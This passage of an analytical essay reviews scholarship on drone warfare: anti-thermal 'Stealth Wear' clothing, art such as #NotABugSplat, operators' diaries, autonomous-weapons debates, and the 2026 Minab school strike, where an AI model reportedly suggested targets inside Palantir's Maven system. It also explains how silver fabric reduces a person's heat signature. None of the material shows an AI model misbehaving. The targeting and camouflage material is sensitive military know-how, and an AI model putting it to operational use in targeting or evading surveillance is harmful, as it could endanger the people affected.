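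The clothes are meant to defeat thermal cameras, which form images from the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Human skin gives off about 98 percent of the theoretical maximum for its temperature, so at night a person stands out brightly against cool ground. Polished silver gives off only a few percent and reflects most of the infrared that reaches it. Harvey used a synthetic fabric with silver-plated fibers, which reflect and scatter the body's heat so that less of it reaches a long-wave infrared camera. Smooth metallic cloth also reflects other heat sources nearby, so he recommends a crushed silver coating to reduce the glare.

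Harvey tested the garments with a thermal camera that had a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, and filmed one demonstration with a handheld camera in New York. He presents the results as photographs, with no measurements of how much the heat signature fell and no tests from an aircraft. The photographs support the principle that clothing can reduce a heat signature, but they are not evidence that these garments would protect anyone in Waziristan. Harvey warns people to use the garments at their own risk.

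Drones carry ordinary daylight cameras too, and a silver burqa would be conspicuous in the sun. An analyst who noticed people hiding their body heat might also interpret this as hostile behavior. Cost is another obstacle. Harvey says an aluminized emergency blanket would do the same job for much less money but is hard to wear.

In *Confronting Privilege in Resistance*, Monahan (2019) asks whether anti-surveillance camouflage can transform systems of oppression or force anyone to recognize people's autonomy. His examples include CV Dazzle, Harvey's earlier camouflage against face detection. Stealth Wear does little to achieve either goal, since it leaves the drone program unchanged and at best helps the person wearing it. Glissant claimed opacity as a right that others must respect, not as a tactic, and someone who needs special clothes to stay unseen is living where others do not respect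 that right.

### Adelman's case against recognition

Rebecca Adelman opens *The Limits of Recognition* with the same clothes by Harvey, and praises him for relying on the people who live under drones rather than on the conscience of those who fly them. She points out that being recognizable as a living human also makes someone in a drone's view recognizable as a target.

Rhee criticizes activists, who in her view underestimate operators' understanding and overestimate their goodness. She also criticizes films that share the activists' faith in the moral value of recognizing victims as human. In *Eye in the Sky* (2015), a girl selling bread outside a house full of militants complicates a planned strike. The American crew sees her, delays the launch and weeps, then fires. The film presents the crew's distress as clearing them of blame.

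Appeals to conscience also exaggerate how much one person decides. Adelman cites the geographer Derek Gregory's calculation that more than 180 people take part in every drone strike. If one of them saw the portrait in the field and refused to continue, commanders could replace that person.

Adelman is especially critical of #NotABugSplat. Its makers chose an innocent, silent child who can only wait for an outsider to notice her, and they offered no information about whether any crew saw the portrait or how it affected the local community. Adelman concludes that the project succeeded more as branding than as intervention. She thinks it may even have widened the distance its makers hoped to close, because they used the girl's face to make the operator feel guilty.

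Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Rhee, because she and Adelman both distrust sympathy that depends on the powerful recognizing themselves in others. Adelman also complains that critics who blame the drone's video-game-like screen overlook how race affects who becomes a target, but Rhee puts race at the center of her account.

Adelman's argument does bear on Rhee's claim that recognition from a drone is impossible. If operators watch people for weeks, know what they are doing and kill them anyway, then recognition happens but doesn't prevent the killing. Rhee's claim can hold only if "recognition" means more than noticing that someone is human. An operator may see that a man is a father and still work within a program that gives the man's life little weight. Rhee could be right in that stronger sense, but the obstacle would then be policy and racial hierarchy rather than the view from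 the air.

Adelman also objects to the word "dehumanization", which is central to Rhee's book. She quotes the historian Walter Johnson, who argues that calling enslaved people "dehumanized" implies that they lost their humanity and leaves later observers to judge when they regained it. Rhee can answer that she means how people are treated and described, not something they lose. Her phrase about drones watching "the already racially dehumanized", as İşcen reports it, is less careful, because it describes the people themselves by what others do to them.

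Some artists have humanized the drone instead of the victim. For *Drone Selfies*, the art collective IOCOSE photographed a drone hovering in front of mirrors in a bedroom, an empty bar and a public restroom, as if it were lonely and vain. In *Drone Vision*, Greene (2015) defends humanized drones in popular culture as a different way of looking at surveillance and violence. Adelman replies that such pictures shift viewers' attention from the dead to the machine, and then to themselves. Rhee's theory also fits these pictures better than it fits the Predator, because here people do attribute human feelings to a drone, while the people under real drones still appear as shapes on a screen.

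### Later readings of the same art

In an essay that Pong introduces in the 2022 collection, Madonna Kalousian reads Behram's portrait more hopefully than Rhee does. She argues that Behram and two other artists, Rooj Alwazir and Mahwish Chishty, directly answer the comparison of victims to insects. Behram and Alwazir use human faces to do this, and all three artists insist on a right to look back at the drone. In Kalousian's reading, the portrait restores the humanity that the slang denied the victims, while in the reading Horgan reports, it marks a loss that no image can repair.

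A printed face cannot look at anything, and nobody has shown that a drone crew saw this one, which weakens Kalousian's reading. But she gives proper weight to Behram, who went to the strike sites and photographed the survivors. His involvement makes it harder to treat #NotABugSplat only as a Western appeal to a Western conscience.

Hoyt focuses instead on the people who shared the picture online. She accepts that it was unlikely to make a pilot abandon a mission, which had led critics to dismiss it as "internet heroin". But she thinks it created an audience that realized its own complicity in the strikes and bore witness to them. Grant-Young finds similar self-questioning in Rhee, though Hoyt is more confident about the result. The hashtag spread widely, but that alone cannot show how many of those who shared it thought about their own part in the war and how many just felt sorry for the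 girl.

Drone war has also become much easier to see since Bridle called it invisible. Pong describes viral posts in Ukraine celebrating the Turkish-made Bayraktar drone, including one on the page of the country's commander-in-chief. Visibility does not turn every audience against drones. But Ukrainians were resisting an invasion, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how Americans would have responded to footage from Waziristan.

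İşcen, who draws on Rhee's chapter, trusts visual evidence more than Rhee does. İşcen takes as a model Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs strikes and presents its findings in courts and art exhibitions. After a strike on Mir Ali, Pakistan, in October 2010, an eyewitness worked with the group in Düsseldorf to rebuild the scene digitally. In the Miranshah case, the group compared shadows in a video and in satellite images and worked out that the video was filmed at about three in the afternoon.

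Such work is compatible with Glissant's right to opacity, even though it depends on exact knowledge of who was where. That right protects people from those who want to classify and rule them, but it does not entitle a government to conceal whom it has killed. The group uses its knowledge to expose an attack that a government wants to hide, and the witness in Düsseldorf chose to help.

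## Drone operators, autonomous weapons and accountability

Rhee uses the phrase "drone labor" to present the crews behind the strikes as workers, whom she thinks the public tends to forget. Leah Horgan's review of *The Robotic Imaginary* reports a stronger claim that operators become unmanly without the danger of ground combat, and also "lose their humanity" as they mechanically kill some people for the sake of American lives.

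Losing one's humanity could mean ceasing to care about the people on the screen, or it could mean being treated as a replaceable part by the Air Force and the public. An operator treated this way may still care a great deal about the people on the screen, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### What operators wrote in their diaries

Operators' private diaries offer some of the best evidence. In *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, the management scholars Rauch and Ansari (2022) drew on 43 personal diaries kept by people in the US Air Force's drone program. The Air Force neither encouraged the diaries nor had access to them. The researchers also interviewed the diarists, read 2,937 documents and visited a US base several times.

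The claim about unmanliness is well supported. Many people in the program called the job "career suicide", and one spoke of serving in the "Chair Force". One veteran had come home from Iraq to a medal, a bonus and a free haircut. After twelve months of drone work in the United States, the same veteran had killed more people than during the whole Iraq tour, but found that nobody cared. Clark (2018), in *Grim Reapers*, interviewed former British drone crews and argues that their work unsettles the usual distinction between masculine and feminine.

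The diaries give much less support to the idea that operators stop caring. Rauch and Ansari found what they call "distanciated intimacy", a closeness that develops from watching people for a long time from far away. One diarist had watched a family celebrate a son's wedding, bury an aunt and bury several cousins after a US strike. Another thought that, apart from their clothes, the people on the screen could have been living in the rural Midwest. After a missile hit, smoke filled the monitors for about half a minute, then the crew had to look for survivors and count the dead.

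This closeness was not always kind. On slow night shifts, one crew flew over a lake district in Afghanistan to check on a local woman they had nicknamed Kim Kardashian and catch up on her love life. They watched this woman, who did not know them, for entertainment. Adelman's view that operators can recognize people as human and still kill them fits these diaries better than the idea that distance makes crews indifferent.

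Operators dealt with their mixed feelings in different ways. Twenty relied on military loyalty and the chain of command, 17 found a new purpose such as protecting ground troops, and seven treated the work as a paycheck. These counts add up to 44, but there were only 43 diarists. Fourteen of them eventually left the Air Force. Among the recent recruits, only one stayed, a technician who repaired the aircraft and took no part in the missions.

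Rauch and Ansari write that they saw no denials of responsibility, but some of their quotations suggest otherwise, even where the speakers don't deny taking part in the killing. One diarist decided, after months of struggle, to stop questioning orders because superiors had more information, leaving the moral decision to a commander. Another person accepted accidental deaths near an insurgent and blamed the dead, asking who would choose to spend time with a murderer.

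The study's sample may be unrepresentative, because people who keep diaries may be more troubled or more reflective than their colleagues, and the researchers found them through referrals. The study also had no comparison group of bomber crews, so it cannot isolate the effect of distance. The diaries do suggest that hours spent watching matter more than distance. Still, 43 diaries add a lot to the few accounts available. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, warns against generalizing about operators because so few have told their stories publicly.

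Rhee's theory better explains how the institution treats its workers. Crews worked shifts of at least eight hours for six days in a row, often without learning why a particular person had become a target. One diarist felt like a "factory war worker". Those who asked for help were told to "man up". Elish likewise found that drone work increasingly resembles civilian employment, with its talk of compensation, flexibility and insecurity.

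Calling both the drone crews and the people they watch "dehumanized" is misleading. Operators suffered from sleeplessness, post-traumatic stress and drug abuse, but they could quit, as fourteen of them did, while the people they targeted had no such choice.

### When software takes over part of the work

The US Defense Department's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, quote this definition but consider weapons completely beyond human control largely a conceptual possibility. Software that only proposes targets falls outside the definition if a person approves each attack, but it can still take over much of the watching and selecting that makes up drone labor.

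Rhee has no known publication devoted to autonomous weapons and no known proposal for regulating them. Her essay on BigDog, which expresses concern about automated war, comes closest. In November 2024, at the Wexner Center for the Arts, she spoke about AI in work and art, not about weapons. She said that people are tempted to see everything about AI as new, even though it reproduces older inequalities of power, labor and race. She also said that her research looks to places where communities have successfully pushed back against AI, regardless of what a company had told them.

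Refusal of this kind is hard to carry over to war because the people under a drone, unlike a town considering a surveillance system, have no say in whether it is used. Those who build the software have more leverage. Fitzgerald recalls in *Death by Data* (2025) that protests by tech workers and the public led Google to drop its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to find and assess targets. Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft continued to support the program.

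Fitzgerald, a media scholar, is mainly concerned with accountability. Armed forces and their suppliers promise that a person oversees the machine and will answer for its mistakes. He thinks this promise can be an illusion when a system processes too much data too quickly for anyone to follow. His chief example is the Lavender system, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to the magazine +972, it scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. One analyst said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military replied that such systems are merely tools for its analysts.

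Twenty seconds is too short for a serious check, but people set that limit. With two hours for each name, the analyst could have looked for other evidence. The example shows that an army can reduce oversight to a formality. Fitzgerald's larger claim, that these systems operate beyond human understanding, needs support from cases in which a careful reviewer with enough time still could not spot the mistake.

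He cites a closer example from the American drone program, where analysts tracked people through their phone data. A whistleblower said that they sometimes learned only months or years later that they had been following the target's mother's phone. They had plenty of time, but their data did not reveal the error.

Fitzgerald also extends responsibility to ordinary users of digital platforms, whose data may help train military software. He may be right about where the training data come from, but if everyone shares responsibility, a bereaved family cannot hold anyone in particular to account.

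### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the California broadcaster KEYT. Another estimate is that about 120 children died. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, although President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame.

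The error had begun years earlier. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. Planners thought the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website.

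The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. Personnel click and drag within a single program to finish in minutes work that once took hours or days. Anthropic's Claude model reportedly ran inside it and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. One person checking them all in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. The actual time per target depends on how many people shared the work, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

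Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike. Later reporting supports them. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform contained alerts.

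Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Fitzgerald distrusts this kind of reassurance about human control, and Amodei's uncertainty suggests how little a supplier may know about the use of its product.

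The Pentagon has published very little. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Investigators sent their findings in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official told KEYT that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). It still had not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

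Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems to describe Minab better than the idea of a machine beyond human understanding, because a reviewer with a current satellite image could have understood the mistake. Fitzgerald's concern about speed is more relevant. If officials skipped the checks to save time, software that sped up the rest of the work may have made the checks seem like the main cause of delay.

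Minab also fits Rhee's theory poorly. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the planners despised the children or compared them to insects, and their records did not show that any children were there.

### Would a machine without hatred kill fewer civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also starts from the contempt that soldiers can feel for the people around them, but he sees robots as a remedy. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

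Arkin argues that because a robot has no life to protect, it can hold fire until it has confirmed a target, even at the risk of destruction. It also acts without fear or a desire for revenge. People under stress tend to fit new evidence to what they already expect, and he thinks a machine could avoid this. It could also combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow, and report crimes by the soldiers it works with.

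Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any attack that would break them. He expects autonomous weapons with this software to commit some violations, but fewer than human soldiers do. He has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they meet that standard, but not a permanent ban.

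This is a serious argument, and evidence of soldiers' contempt strengthens it, because a weapon that cannot hate has an obvious appeal if hatred leads people to kill civilians.

Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber reply in *Human–Machine Autonomies* (2016) that programmers cannot simply turn the rules of war into code, because applying them takes judgment about a particular situation. A rule against attacking civilians helps only after someone has recognized a civilian, and programmers cannot list in advance everything that recognition depends on. In later work that Fitzgerald quotes, Suchman describes a "reinvention of accuracy" in algorithmic warfare. A missile can land where its operators aimed and still kill the wrong people, as happened at Minab.

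In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who is to blame if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime that nobody could have predicted. It seems unfair to punish the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. A government could partly solve this problem by making the commander who activates the weapon liable for whatever it does. Commanders might then use such weapons more cautiously, though some would face punishment for events they could not have foreseen.

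An autonomous weapon would feel no hatred, but it would still apply its users' categories. One of Rauch and Ansari's diarists was ashamed that the drone program defined any male above 12 as a combatant. A weapon using this definition would apply it to every 13-year-old boy it found, without the hesitation a human crew might feel.

Arkin's idea is more convincing as a way to stop attacks than as a reason to let machines start them. A weapon does not have to be autonomous for software to block its use. In Minab, for example, software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the walls around the school and blocked the strike.

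### Chandler's objection to the word "dehumanizing"

In *A Drone Manifesto*, Katherine F. Chandler, a scholar of culture and politics at Georgetown University, argues that many critics who call drones dehumanizing assume, as the people who promote drones do, that humans and machines are separate. In Chandler's view, a drone is a network of both, in which pilots, image analysts, lawyers and commanders work through aircraft and satellites.

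Chandler traces the separation to the Firebee, a target drone that the American manufacturer Ryan Aeronautical unveiled in 1953. The company's magazine described a bee with an "electronic brain" that responded to "ghostlike controls", although a person on the ground was steering it. She finds the same habit in a 2015 headline announcing that a drone had killed a hacker. Such headlines leave out everyone who took part in the decision.

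Her main example from the critics' side is George Brant's play *Grounded* (2013), about a fighter pilot who switches to flying drones. The pilot feels no remorse about firing missiles from a jet and breaks down only after the switch, when she mistakes a child on her screen for her own daughter. Chandler asks why the earlier killing should disturb the audience any less.

Chandler does not discuss Rhee, and the objection only partly applies to her. Rhee insists that a person judges the silhouette on the screen, which is close to Chandler's view. The claim that operators lose their humanity by killing "mechanistically", in Horgan's summary, is more vulnerable to it. That claim treats cruelty as belonging to machines, but people have killed without machines' help for most of history.

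The objection also matters for accountability, because saying "AI bombed a school" hides the officials who skipped the checks, just as the 1953 article hid the man at the controls. But describing a strike as the work of a network can let each member blame someone else. Chandler is aware of this danger, and writes that Yemen's apparent cooperation in US strikes does not absolve the United States of responsibility for civilian deaths.

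### Law and policy in late 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their seventh review conference. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The campaign lists race and "digital dehumanisation" among its concerns, so part of Rhee's subject has reached the diplomatic debate, though her book may not have influenced it.

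The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on November 21, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding.

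Løvold's headline blames the United States as well as Russia. The Defense Department's 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that the Pentagon was still pressing for autonomous weapons in March 2026, as investigators looked into the Minab strike.

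A treaty using the Pentagon's definition would not have covered the Minab strike if a person approved the target, however quickly. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, warned about "AI in the targeting cycle" as well as autonomous weapons. To prevent a similar strike, a rule on targeting software would have to specify how recent the intelligence must be and who must check it before anyone fires.
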